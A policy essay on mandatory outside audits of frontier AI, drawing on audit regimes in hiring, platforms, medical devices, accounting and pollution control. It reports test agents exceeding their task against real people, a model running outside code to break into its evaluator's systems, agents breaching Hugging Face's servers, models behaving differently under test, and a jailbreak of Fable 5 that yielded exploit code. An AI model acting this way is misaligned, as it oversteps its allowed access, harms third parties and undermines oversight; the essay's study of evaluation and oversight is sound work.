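AISI gave AI agents internet access during a cybersecurity test because a real attacker would have it. In a few runs, the agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI reported the incident in August and paused its highest-risk cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes what AISI changed before restarting most of its work around the start of October. AISI tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them.

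In another case, AISI accidentally set up a test that was impossible to solve. The model was so persistent that it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. The attempt triggered a security alert, but AISI found no damage or leak.

AISI is one of the best-funded evaluators in the world and had help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, so a smaller organisation might find such tests even harder to contain. This is a good reason to require evaluators to meet security standards before they run the most dangerous tests. The case for leaving the testing to developers is weaker, because AISI's incident was one of several across the sector, and AISI disclosed what went wrong and paused, as a competent evaluator should. But if a mandate had relied on AISI alone, companies would have had to wait out the pause or release models without those tests.

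Protecting a company's secrets looks more manageable. Auditors can work at the company's offices, use computers it has secured, or split the work so that nobody sees everything. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already let financial auditors and potential buyers see very sensitive information. A more ambitious approach uses protected hardware to stop the evaluator from copying the model and the developer from seeing the tests. Anthropic and AISI have tried this, but only on small systems not in commercial use. For now, the deepest examinations will probably have to take place inside the company because they require access to the weights.

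### Checking promises and judging safety

The evidence that auditing is immature is strongest for judgements about whether a model is safe. Such a judgement needs a reliable test, an agreed limit on acceptable risk and some confidence that the model behaves the same way when it isn't being observed. All three are now in doubt, so auditors could not honestly certify a model as safe even if a law required it. They can report narrower findings, such as that a specific attack succeeded or that a company's evidence did not support its conclusion.

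A compliance audit, which checks whether a company kept its own rules, is much easier. An auditor can compare the date of a biological test with the date of a release without a theory of how AI models work, and this check works even if the model recognises when it is being tested. Auditing information security is also easier because audits of companies' computer security are already well established, although methods for protecting model weights are less developed.

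Even so, auditors have had little practice at this kind of audit in AI. Most outside work has examined models, and Brundage and colleagues knew of no established precedents for assessing a company's risk culture or internal processes. An accounting firm can follow a paper trail but may not notice that a company ran its biological test on the wrong version of the model. An AI evaluator would probably notice, but may never have audited a company. The two could work together, as the paper suggests, and could probably start before anyone agrees on a test for safety.

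The main obstacle is that companies' promises are vague. If a framework forbids releasing a model that gives "significant" help to a novice, an auditor can confirm that the company discussed the question but not that it got the answer right. If the framework requires a delay whenever more than five of 20 novices complete a certain task with the model's help, an auditor can check how many did. Brundage and colleagues think outsiders have done little verification partly because companies' claims have not been specific enough to verify. A company can change that by making its rules more precise, but this also makes it easier for an auditor to show that it broke them.

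## Whether a mandate would build the audit field or produce empty audits

If auditors can check whether a company keeps its promises but can't yet certify that its models are safe, a law requiring audits could either help build the audit field or produce empty audits.

The hopeful view is that a mandate would make the audit field mature. Few organisations will spend two years training staff for clients who can cancel at any time, and few people will write a detailed standard that nobody has to use. The usual example is company accounts. In 1933, when auditors' methods were still crude, US law began to require audits of companies that sold shares to the public. Five years later, the drug company McKesson & Robbins was found to have invented about $19 million of assets, including inventory in warehouses that its auditors had never visited. The profession then made it standard to check inventory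 in person. Similarly, the United States began certifying aircraft in 1927, decades before engineers understood how repeated flights crack a pressurised cabin.

The opposing view is that a mandate imposed too early creates a market for the cheapest audit that satisfies the law. Companies collect certificates, and customers and officials relax although the danger has not fallen. A bad standard can also last, because the firms that profit from it will defend it. The McKesson case supports this view too, since investors had relied for years on audited accounts that were false.

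If the first view is right, a mandate is likely to bring more auditors and, in time, better audits. If the second is right, mandatory audits are likely to pass almost everyone and miss faults that a sceptical outsider can find. Mandates in four other fields provide a partial test of these predictions.

### Hiring software in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023, after two delays. Employers that use certain automated hiring tools must hire an independent auditor every year to check each tool for bias by race and sex. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing its selection rate by that of the group selected most often. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.6. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign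 of possible discrimination, but the city's law doesn't require any particular result.

Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for these documents in the law's first autumn (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching as a job applicant would. Of 391 employers, 18 had published an audit and 13 a notice. Audits were hardly more common among the 267 employers with openings in the city, 14 of which had published one.

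That doesn't mean 95% of employers broke the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet these conditions, so two could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers therefore couldn't tell a violation from an exemption, a situation they named "null compliance". Their sample also consisted largely of employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent shops or warehouses.

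The audits they did find were favorable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. In a related study, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit and then not published it. This makes financial sense, because the city could fine an employer up to $1,500 a day for each violation, but a published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant win a much larger sum in court.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for longer and found more mixed results. By November 2024 they had collected 116 audits by 11 auditors, and 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. One audit can contain dozens of ratios, so this is compatible with the earlier count. The bigger problem was the data. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. About a sixth of the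 reports used test data instead of records of real applicants. In at least one case the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, and an audit of such scores will find little bias however biased the tool is. The law requires a new audit every year, but the researchers could find only 13 successors to the 25 reports from 2023.

Even with good data, an audit may miss discrimination. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, describes a Stanford study in which hiring tools could pass a bias audit and still discriminate by race and role.

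New York City rarely caught bad audits. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review that the state comptroller published in December 2025. The city's enforcement agency had examined 32 published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When the staff called the city's helpline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the agency. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has since gained money, staff and a more aggressive commissioner, so enforcement may improve.

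This is close to what pessimists would predict, but immature auditing explains only part of it, since nobody needed better science to know that a hiring tool can't be assessed with random numbers. Although the mandate did produce auditors, much of their work was poor because the law let employers decide whether it covered them, set no minimum result and didn't penalize bad audits.

A frontier AI law would be easier to enforce because there are only a handful of developers, and a regulator could read every report. But null compliance could reappear if the law applies above a certain amount of training compute, because only the developer knows exactly how much it used. Legislators could prevent this by requiring developers to report their training compute to the regulator.

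### Large platforms in Europe

Under Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act, the largest online platforms and search engines, including some run by Meta and Google, must hire an independent auditor at least once a year to check whether they comply with the Act. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) explains that an auditor who is not satisfied must recommend specific fixes, and that the platform must publish the report. This mandate came before its standards, since the European Commission published its detailed rules for the audits in February 2024, when the first audit year was already under way.

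Auditors appeared quickly, but most were existing firms. KPMG, Deloitte and EY did nearly all of the first round of audits under the Digital Services Act, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments*. The exceptions were FTI Consulting, which audited X, and Holistic AI, which audited Wikipedia. Holistic AI was also one of the two most frequent auditors in New York, so a small specialist can use what it learns under one mandate when working under another. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) argues that the European and British platform laws laid the foundations of an algorithm-auditing industry, and that looks right so far, although the big accounting firms have most of the business.

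The auditors found fault with most services. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that in 2024 Wikipedia was the only one of 19 services whose audit contained no negative conclusion. In 2025, 19 of the 21 services that published reports received a negative overall opinion.

Readers learn very little from that overall opinion, however, because failing a single duty makes it negative. Google (2025) complained that EY had to rate every service negative even though it had found them compliant with 331 obligations, or 94% of those it audited. Meta's first audit found full compliance with over 90% of 54 provisions, according to MSPoweruser's *Meta's DSA compliance reached "90%" across 54 evaluated sub-articles*, and the company had already fixed two of the five faults. Google's complaint is fair, because a negative opinion might reflect either a missing document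 or a serious failure to protect children. An AI audit should therefore give a separate result for each duty.

Results for individual duties improved in the second round. KPMG (2026) calculated that negative conclusions fell from 11% to 6%, while fully positive ones rose from 72% to 79%. KPMG has a stake in the audits' reputation because it does some of them, including TikTok's first, which is one of the four that *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examines. The figures also can't show whether the platforms improved or the auditors became more lenient.

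DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares how auditors checked eight platforms against a rule on labelling influencers' paid posts. All eight platforms passed, although the auditors understood the rule differently and some checked compliance much less rigorously than others. The mandate had created a working market for audits, but the auditors did not yet share a common standard.

A weak audit does less harm in Europe than it might elsewhere, because the Commission can investigate for itself. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) notes that the Commission bases its fines, including a recent one against X, on its own legal findings and uses the audits only as factual background. A company therefore can't rely on a clean report for protection. Anthropic's framework includes an option that would remove this safeguard by barring the agency from acting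 on its own assessment of risk.

The European audits check written legal duties, which is familiar work for accounting firms. They are good evidence that Congress could require compliance audits of AI developers fairly soon, but much weaker evidence about whether a mandate would lead anyone to learn how to test if a model can help with biological weapons.

### Medical devices and the queue for certificates

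The EU's Medical Device Regulation is a closer parallel to testing before release. A manufacturer can't sell most devices above the lowest risk class until a private certifier, called a notified body, has approved them. The EU passed the regulation in 2017 and made existing certifiers qualify again under stricter rules. The first certifier qualified in January 2019. The regulation took effect in May 2021, after a one-year delay for the pandemic. By then about 20 certifiers had qualified, compared with more than 50 under the old rules.

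This led to a backlog of applications. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications and received 1,990 certificates, according to European Commission figures. Hospitals risked losing devices they had used for years, so in 2023 the EU moved the deadline for older devices from May 2024 to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk. Many manufacturers had also applied late or sent incomplete files, so the shortage of certifiers was not the only cause of the backlog.

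The number of certifiers later recovered to about 50, so demand did build the field. But this took roughly eight years after the law passed, and the EU had to postpone much of the requirement in the meantime.

The queue for AI audits would be far shorter, because developers release perhaps a few dozen frontier models a year, while the European market has hundreds of thousands of kinds of medical device. But the device certifiers had decades of experience with similar products, whereas AI evaluators are still working out how to test for loss of control.

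### Company accounts before and after Sarbanes-Oxley

By 2001 the United States had required company audits for almost 70 years and had plenty of auditors and detailed standards. Yet the energy company Enron collapsed that year, after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved misleading accounts. Even a mature field can evidently produce empty audits. After decades of experience, the profession still largely supervised itself.

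Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to write auditing standards, inspect audit firms and punish bad work. Google names this board as one of the models for FARO. The Act also required auditors to report on whether a company's internal controls over its accounts were working. This requirement took effect for larger companies in November 2004, so the board had more than two years to set itself up and write a standard.

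In the first year, auditors found a serious weakness at roughly one in six of these companies. The number of companies correcting their past accounts rose until 2006 and then fell by more than half within three years. Auditors may have first exposed old errors and then deterred new ones, but they may also have been looking less hard by then. It is also difficult to separate the Act's effect from other changes, such as the greater caution of everyone involved after the scandals.

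The first standard for internal controls was so expensive to follow that the board replaced it in 2007. This supports a modest version of the hopeful view, in which a mandate starts with a poor standard and people learn to write a better one by using it. Smaller companies never had to have their internal controls audited, because the SEC repeatedly postponed the requirement and Congress permanently exempted them in 2010.

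AI models are harder to audit than financial accounts because a model, unlike a bank balance, may behave differently when it recognises a test. If financial auditors needed close supervision to be reliable, evaluators of AI models will probably need at least as much.

### How many reviews a mandate would need

The design of an audit requirement affects the workload. Suppose six developers each make six releases a year that qualify for a 30-day review. There would be 36 reviews a year, with about three running at any time. If the law instead required a review of each developer every six months, there would be 12 a year.

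Twelve company reviews could take as much work as testing 36 releases, because reviewing a whole company takes longer than testing one model. If a team of ten needs one month to test a release and three months to review a company, both designs take 30 person-years of work a year.

The two kinds of review differ more in scheduling. An agency can spread company reviews evenly and keep three teams busy all the time, but developers release models when they are ready. If releases came at random, more than three reviews would be running about a third of the time, and it would take five teams to meet demand on 92% of days. Reviews before release would therefore need about 50 people instead of 30, and some of them would often have no model to test. Real peaks would probably be higher, because companies often time releases in response to a rival's.

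Fifty people would be a large share of the few hundred who worked full-time on evaluating frontier AI in early 2026. Legislators could reduce the number needed by requiring audits only for major releases. If only two releases a year from each developer qualified, about one review would be under way at a time on average, and three teams could meet demand on 98% of days.

### When the duty should begin

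The main proposals differ in what has to happen before an outside evaluation of models or their risks becomes compulsory.

| Proposal | What starts the duty | How it could start too early | How it might never start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Six months pass after the law's enactment | Good evaluators are all busy, so weak ones get the work | Congress postpones the date |
| OpenAI | CAISI has enough expertise and staff | Officials declare CAISI ready too soon | Congress underfunds CAISI |
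| Hassabis | The test protocol is "effective and robust" | The body approves its own protocol | Nobody agrees that the protocol is proven |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | A year passes after the first licensed evaluator has room for a client | One evaluator can't serve every developer | No evaluator gets a licence |

Anthropic's six months would be long enough for an existing evaluator to sign a contract and start work, but much too short to set up a licensing system, given that the first European device certifier took about 20 months to requalify. Anthropic's framework also has no exception for a developer that finds every qualified evaluator busy. The agency would then have to penalise the developer or accept a weaker evaluator, and it would probably feel pressure to accept the weaker evaluator. A better solution would be an extension of a few months, published with the developer's evidence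 that it had looked for an evaluator.

OpenAI's condition should prevent a queue like Europe's, but it needs a fallback in case Congress never funds CAISI properly. The law could include a measurable test, such as whether CAISI has completed six voluntary evaluations on time, and a final date after which certified private assessors would do whatever CAISI could not. OpenAI already wants such assessors for other work, and it suggests using AI to help build the field. That might add capacity faster than hiring, though someone would have to check the AI's work.

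Waiting for proof, as Hassabis proposes, could take the longest. Google's paper is even less definite, since it leaves audits of the models themselves to "the longer term", and Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, describes the audits as "voluntary". The history of accounting counts against this approach. In 1933 nobody had shown that an audit would catch an invented warehouse, and because companies were already using audits, the profession discovered that they didn't. Voluntary trials can teach some of the same lessons, and they would be a safer way to learn about a test for biological weapons, where a missed danger could cost far more than $19 million.

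The FRONTIER Act's trigger requires too little capacity, since one licensed evaluator would start the clock for every very large developer. Europe had its first requalified certifier in January 2019 and still had a long queue for certification almost four years later. It would be safer to start the clock when licensed evaluators can audit all the developers the law covers, again with a final date.

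Governments sometimes postpone even fixed dates. New York delayed its law twice, the EU moved its medical device deadlines, and the SEC's postponements ended in an exemption. But officials have to postpone a date publicly and give a reason, whereas a condition can go unmet for years without anyone having to decide anything.

Different kinds of audit should become mandatory at different times. Compliance audits could begin within about a year, since accounting firms took on the European platform audits almost immediately. Reviews of risk reports could follow Anthropic's schedule if the agency could grant short extensions. Compulsory tests before major releases should wait until there are enough teams for the busiest months, with a final deadline so that they can't be postponed indefinitely.

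Starting early would also be less risky if the law limited what auditors could claim. One New York audit that relied entirely on test data came with a dashboard that showed every result in green. The law could require AI evaluators to disclose the limits of their work, as the AI Evaluator Forum's standard already does, and forbid them from declaring a model safe until a test exists that could justify the claim.

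## Who should choose and pay the auditor

Even a well-timed mandatory audit can be poor if the developer picks the auditor. In most audit markets, the audited company chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm next year, so the auditor gains by being lenient. A developer can also talk to three evaluators and hire the one that asks for the fewest documents, a practice Anthropic calls "evaluator shopping".

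The small number of frontier developers makes the problem worse. An accounting firm with 500 clients can afford to lose one over a critical report. An evaluator with four clients that each pay $1 million would lose a quarter of its income if one left, and the other three would probably learn the reason.

If a body funded jointly by the leading companies chooses the auditor, those companies could use it to burden their rivals. They could favour tests that suit their own products, or demand work that costs every developer the same amount. A $1 million audit is trivial for the largest developers, but it is 5% of the budget of one that spends $20 million. The same body could also be too lenient with its own members.

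### The Gujarat experiment

The best experimental evidence on lenient auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The regulator recertified auditors every two years and could decertify any who filed false reports, and no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the regulator seldom checked the reports. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

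Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year trial with the regulator that covered 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough for a proper audit and a small profit.
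- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within two weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported 7% of readings for particles in boiler smoke as over the legal limit, but 59% were over it when the engineers repeated the measurements. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The reforms cut these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the choice of more honest firms does not fully explain the improvement.

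Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The drop was mostly in water pollution and came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mostly for extreme violations, so an honest report was unlikely to bring such a penalty on a plant slightly over the limit.

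Auditors under the old system misreported more than a quarter of their readings, even though they were licensed and could lose their licences. Many proposals for AI audits rely heavily on licensing, which does little if nobody checks the licensed firms' work.

The researchers tested the reforms as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. They also warn that the effect might fade after two years, for example if the engineers began to collude with the auditors.

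Smoke readings differ from AI evaluations mainly in that a second team can repeat a reading with the same instrument, whereas two honest evaluators may disagree about whether a model could escape its developer's control. Paying AI evaluators for agreeing with a second team would therefore be a mistake, because an evaluator who found a danger the second team missed would lose money.

Surprise rechecks would transfer better to AI audits. If evaluators did 12 company reviews a year, CAISI would need to recheck only two or three to match Gujarat's rate. It could confirm that the evaluator ran the tests it listed and saw the documents it cited, and repeat any attack that worked.

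### Rating agencies, FINRA and Boeing

Credit-rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but since the 1970s the companies that issue the bonds have mostly paid. In 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day, and it later downgraded 83% of them. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, call issuer-paid ratings the closest analogy to AI companies paying their own evaluators.

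The conflict of interest was only part of the problem, because the agencies' models also assumed that house prices would not fall sharply across the whole country at once, a mistake that an honest evaluator could make too. A study that Duflo and colleagues cite better isolates the effect of payment by comparing ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake, which is worrying for AI evaluation, where one developer may supply a quarter of an evaluator's income.

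In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign rating agencies to certain new securities. The final law only called for the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC never adopted it. Taking away a company's choice of auditor may therefore be harder politically than in practice.

FINRA, the model for Google's plan, is funded by the industry it oversees, but it can inspect firms, fine them and ban individuals from the business. It has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry (Thomas, 2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*), and the SEC can change its rules. Even so, FINRA and its predecessor regularly examined the brokerage of Bernard Madoff, who had once sat on the predecessor's board, without discovering his huge investment fraud, which came to light in 2008.

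Industry funding doesn't fully explain that failure, because the SEC also missed the fraud despite repeated warnings. FINRA's defence was that the fraud took place in Madoff's investment advisory business, over which it had no authority. An AI standards body that examined models only before public release would similarly miss models that a company uses internally.

FINRA's independence may also be hard to copy. It has more than 3,000 member firms, so its budget depends little on any single firm, but an AI body might start with six members. Nguyen and colleagues also report concerns that even a public majority can drift from public priorities as its members' conflicts of interest change.

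The FAA, which Amodei took as his model, has never had enough staff to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises the manufacturer's employees to do many of the checks. Boeing paid these employees and, from 2009, also managed them. In a 2016 company survey that congressional investigators later published, 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a flight-control system repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about that system.

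This is a strong warning against treating a developer's own staff as independent evaluators, but it doesn't show that delegation always fails. Flying became much safer during decades when the FAA relied on manufacturers' employees, and a company that hides information can also mislead a government inspector.

Thomas proposes something similar for AI. Developers would employ safety officers who sign off on evaluations, and the standards body could license them. Officers could lose their licence for approving a bad evaluation, but they could keep it if they changed employers. Their employer would still control their pay and promotion, so their signatures should supplement outside evaluation, not replace it.

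### How the companies' plans compare

The table compares the companies' proposals with the two systems in Gujarat.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Check on the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | Certification, with little review of reports |
| Gujarat, reformed | Random assignment | A central fund | Independent engineers repeat 20% of readings |
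| Anthropic, basic duty | The developer | Not specified | An agency may object to an unqualified or conflicted evaluator |
| Anthropic, further options | Random assignment among highly rated evaluators | Government or a pooled fund | Ratings or licences |
| OpenAI, annual audit | The developer | Not specified | Common audit standards |
| OpenAI, technical assessments | Not specified | Not specified | CAISI certification |
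| Google | The developer | The developer | FARO verifies the audit |

Anthropic's further options are the closest to the Gujarat reforms, but they are only suggestions. The basic duty it proposes looks much more like the old system, in which audited firms picked their own auditors. Anthropic also says that evaluators should certify their independence, and that the law could include cooling-off periods before their staff take jobs at AI companies. Those rules would help against obvious conflicts, but evaluators would still hope to be hired again.

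Random assignment would do so, though it works less well with few evaluators. Suppose three organisations are qualified and one is lenient. A developer that can choose its evaluator will always hire the lenient one, while a lottery gives it a one in three chance of getting that evaluator. If the lottery runs every year, the chance of drawing the lenient evaluator three times in a row is one in 27.

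Changing auditors every year is wasteful, however, when an evaluator needs months to understand a company. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when auditors have to learn how a complicated client works. For reviews of a whole AI company, three-year assignments would be a reasonable compromise, with surprise rechecks in case the lottery assigns a poor auditor. Tests for a specific danger would need a separate lottery among specialists.

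Zuckerberg's warning against centralised control also raises the question of whether companies that sell closed models could use each remedy against an open-weight rival. A lottery would be hard for them to abuse if they didn't decide which auditors were on the list. A pooled fund is also fairly safe if the law sets each company's contribution and the contributors have no say in how the money is spent.

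Ratings are easier to bias. An agency could give evaluators lower ratings for comparing an open-weight model with models that people can already download, even though that comparison is often fair. Anthropic suggests rating evaluators on the rigour of their public reasoning, which is better than rating them on how many problems they find because it doesn't reward a particular result.

Meta's rivals would have no formal vote in a licensing system or in OpenAI's plan for CAISI to certify assessors. They could still have influence, since OpenAI wants CAISI to develop some of its methods with them. OpenAI doesn't say who would assign an assessor to a developer. If developers could choose from the certified list, they could still pick the most lenient assessor.

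The July text of the FRONTIER Act has the same weakness. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) favours the Act's licensed verifiers over an industry-run body because they would be outside the laboratories. That answers Meta's concern about being judged by rivals, but each developer would still hire its own verifier. The threat of losing its licence would keep a verifier strict only if someone was likely to discover its mistakes.

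The concern about rivals is most serious for Google's FARO, because its board would include industry representatives. If six developers elected the industry members by majority vote, and five of the six mainly sold closed models, those five could fill every industry seat. FINRA reserves some of its industry seats for small firms, and an AI body could reserve seats for open-weight developers.

Thomas wants independent members to outnumber industry members by two or three, but each new independent would need majority support from both the industry members and the sitting independents, because he thinks independents need the industry's respect. The rule would also let companies block anyone they expected to be strict. Under his plan, the supervising agency could veto a weak candidate but couldn't appoint a stronger one.

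His treatment of open-weight models would address Meta's concern better, because the government supervisor, not the industry body, would set the rules for them. Companies that deploy open-weight models would have no vote in the industry body, but their competitors wouldn't write their rules.

There is still a practical reason to use industry money. Thomas estimates that a high-quality AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year, more than Congress lets civil servants earn. He would raise the money through a levy on companies that provide computing power, with upper and lower limits set by law. The levy would dilute any one developer's influence, although Google is also a large provider.

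Nguyen and colleagues would go further and fund different parts of the work from different sources. The safety standards would be written with non-industry money only, while the companies would pay for shared testing tools. Institutions with a record of public-interest work would do the evaluations. This protects against capture better than a narrow independent majority on one board, because companies would have no financial influence over the people who decide what counts as safe. Someone would have to find the non-industry money, though, and public funding would bring back the uncertainty of annual budgets.

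### When access is the payment

Nonprofit evaluators such as METR can raise money from donors instead of AI companies, but they still need a company's permission to examine its unreleased models. According to Nguyen and colleagues, companies now grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements. An evaluator can therefore become lenient in the hope of seeing the next model, just as an auditor can in the hope of getting next year's contract.

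Nguyen and colleagues propose multi-year agreements that tie a company's funding for evaluators to access, including access to internal models, so that it can't quietly withdraw either one. A legal right to access would be stronger, because a company could not avoid it by refusing to sign. Without such a right, assigning evaluators at random and paying them from pooled funds would achieve little, since the company could give less access to an evaluator it didn't want.

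Access also depends on the employees who answer an evaluator's questions. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's side of it.

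The two sides disagree about why OpenAI fired the three researchers. The Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that OpenAI said an investigation found the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". According to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), OpenAI also told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

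Korbak said OpenAI had told him orally, not in writing, that it fired him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang said the company's stated reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In a joint letter, they denied leaking concerns about a new model to the press or doing anything wrong in their contact with METR. They feared that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

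OpenAI has not disclosed its specific reasons, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. If OpenAI is right, it enforced the kind of confidentiality rule that any company with valuable secrets needs, but if Korbak is right, he lost his job over how he carried out an audit that OpenAI had requested. In either case, other employees may now tell evaluators less when they are unsure what they are allowed to share, and the evaluators may never learn what was withheld.

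Congress could reduce that uncertainty. Anthropic and OpenAI propose protecting employees who report safety concerns to the authorities or other appropriate recipients, but neither explicitly includes evaluators. A law could protect employees who answer an evaluator's questions in good faith, and require the company to state in writing, before the audit begins, what its staff may share. The evaluator would have to keep trade secrets confidential, and the law would not protect an employee who gave the same material to a newspaper.

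## What should follow from a bad finding, and what delay costs

Even an honest evaluator with good access achieves little if nobody has to act on its findings. Suppose an evaluator reports on 1 March that a model gives significant help with a biological weapon despite its safeguards. The developer disputes the finding and plans to release the model on 15 March, because a competitor will launch a similar one that month.

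### One finding under four plans

| Plan | Who decides | Grounds for stopping the release | Time limit | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | An agency, or a court at its request | An evaluation finds a significant risk of catastrophe despite safeguards | None given | Fast-track court review |
| OpenAI's blueprint | The developer | None, as CAISI only advises | A legal deadline for CAISI, length left open | Nothing to appeal |
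| Hassabis's body, voluntary phase | The developer | None | Review starts up to 30 days before release | Nothing to appeal |
| Hassabis's body, compulsory phase | The body | The model fails the body's tests | None given | None described |
| Meta's board | The directors | The release breaks criteria the board approved | None given | None described |

Only the compulsory phase of Hassabis's plan would clearly stop this release on 15 March. The model would fail, and its developer could not sell it in the United States until it passed. The plan has no appeal, which is a serious omission because the developer's competitors would help fund the body that failed it. Under Google's version of the body, the supervising agency's veto could work as an appeal if the law let a developer ask for it.

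Anthropic's plan is less certain to work than its reputation suggests. Axios describes Amodei as wanting an agency that can block a release immediately, "from Day 1", but the framework offers that power only as an option. It also lets the agency act when an evaluation finds that models "as deployed" pose a significant risk, and on 1 March the developer has not yet released the model. Anthropic surely means to cover this case, but a lawyer could argue that there is no violation until 15 March, or that significant help with a weapon is not the same as a significant risk of catastrophe. If Congress also made the agency sue for every remedy, the model might be on sale before a judge ruled, unless the agency got a temporary order.

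Under OpenAI's blueprint, the developer could launch on 15 March if it published CAISI's finding and its own response. Most companies would probably hesitate to launch a product alongside a federal warning about biological weapons. A company that is falling behind and has little reputation to lose would be the most likely to do it. In Hassabis's voluntary phase, developers might not face even the pressure of a public warning, because his essay includes no requirement to publish the result.

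At Meta, the decision would stay inside the company, with what the newsletter Sources describes as a new independent committee of the board. If the board's safety criteria rule out significant biological help and the directors believe the evaluator, they would presumably tell management to wait. But Meta's essay doesn't explicitly give them the power to stop a release, and Meta wouldn't have to tell anyone outside the company about the disagreement.

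The developer in the hypothetical case might be able to block most biology questions on 15 March and narrow the filter later, an option that none of the plans discusses. When Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model in June 2026, its filter for dangerous biology questions was still crude, so the company made it very broad. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that waiting for a better filter would have delayed general access by weeks or months. With a broad filter, biologists would lose a useful tool for a while, and someone would have to check quickly that the filter worked. This would not work for an open-weight model, because users can run it without the filter.

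### What the government did in June 2026

The US government intervened twice that summer without such a law, and the two cases are the best evidence on how a power to block might work.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

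The order gave no details of the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by Amazon researchers who found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Many found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the exploit, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, attackers could still use other models to do everything described in the report after Fable was switched off.

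Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected to the government's standard, under which finding one narrow way round a model's safeguards was enough to recall it. Anthropic did not believe that any developer could make safeguards perfect, so testers would always find some way round them. It wrote that applying this standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The statement also repeated the company's support for a legal power to block, under a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

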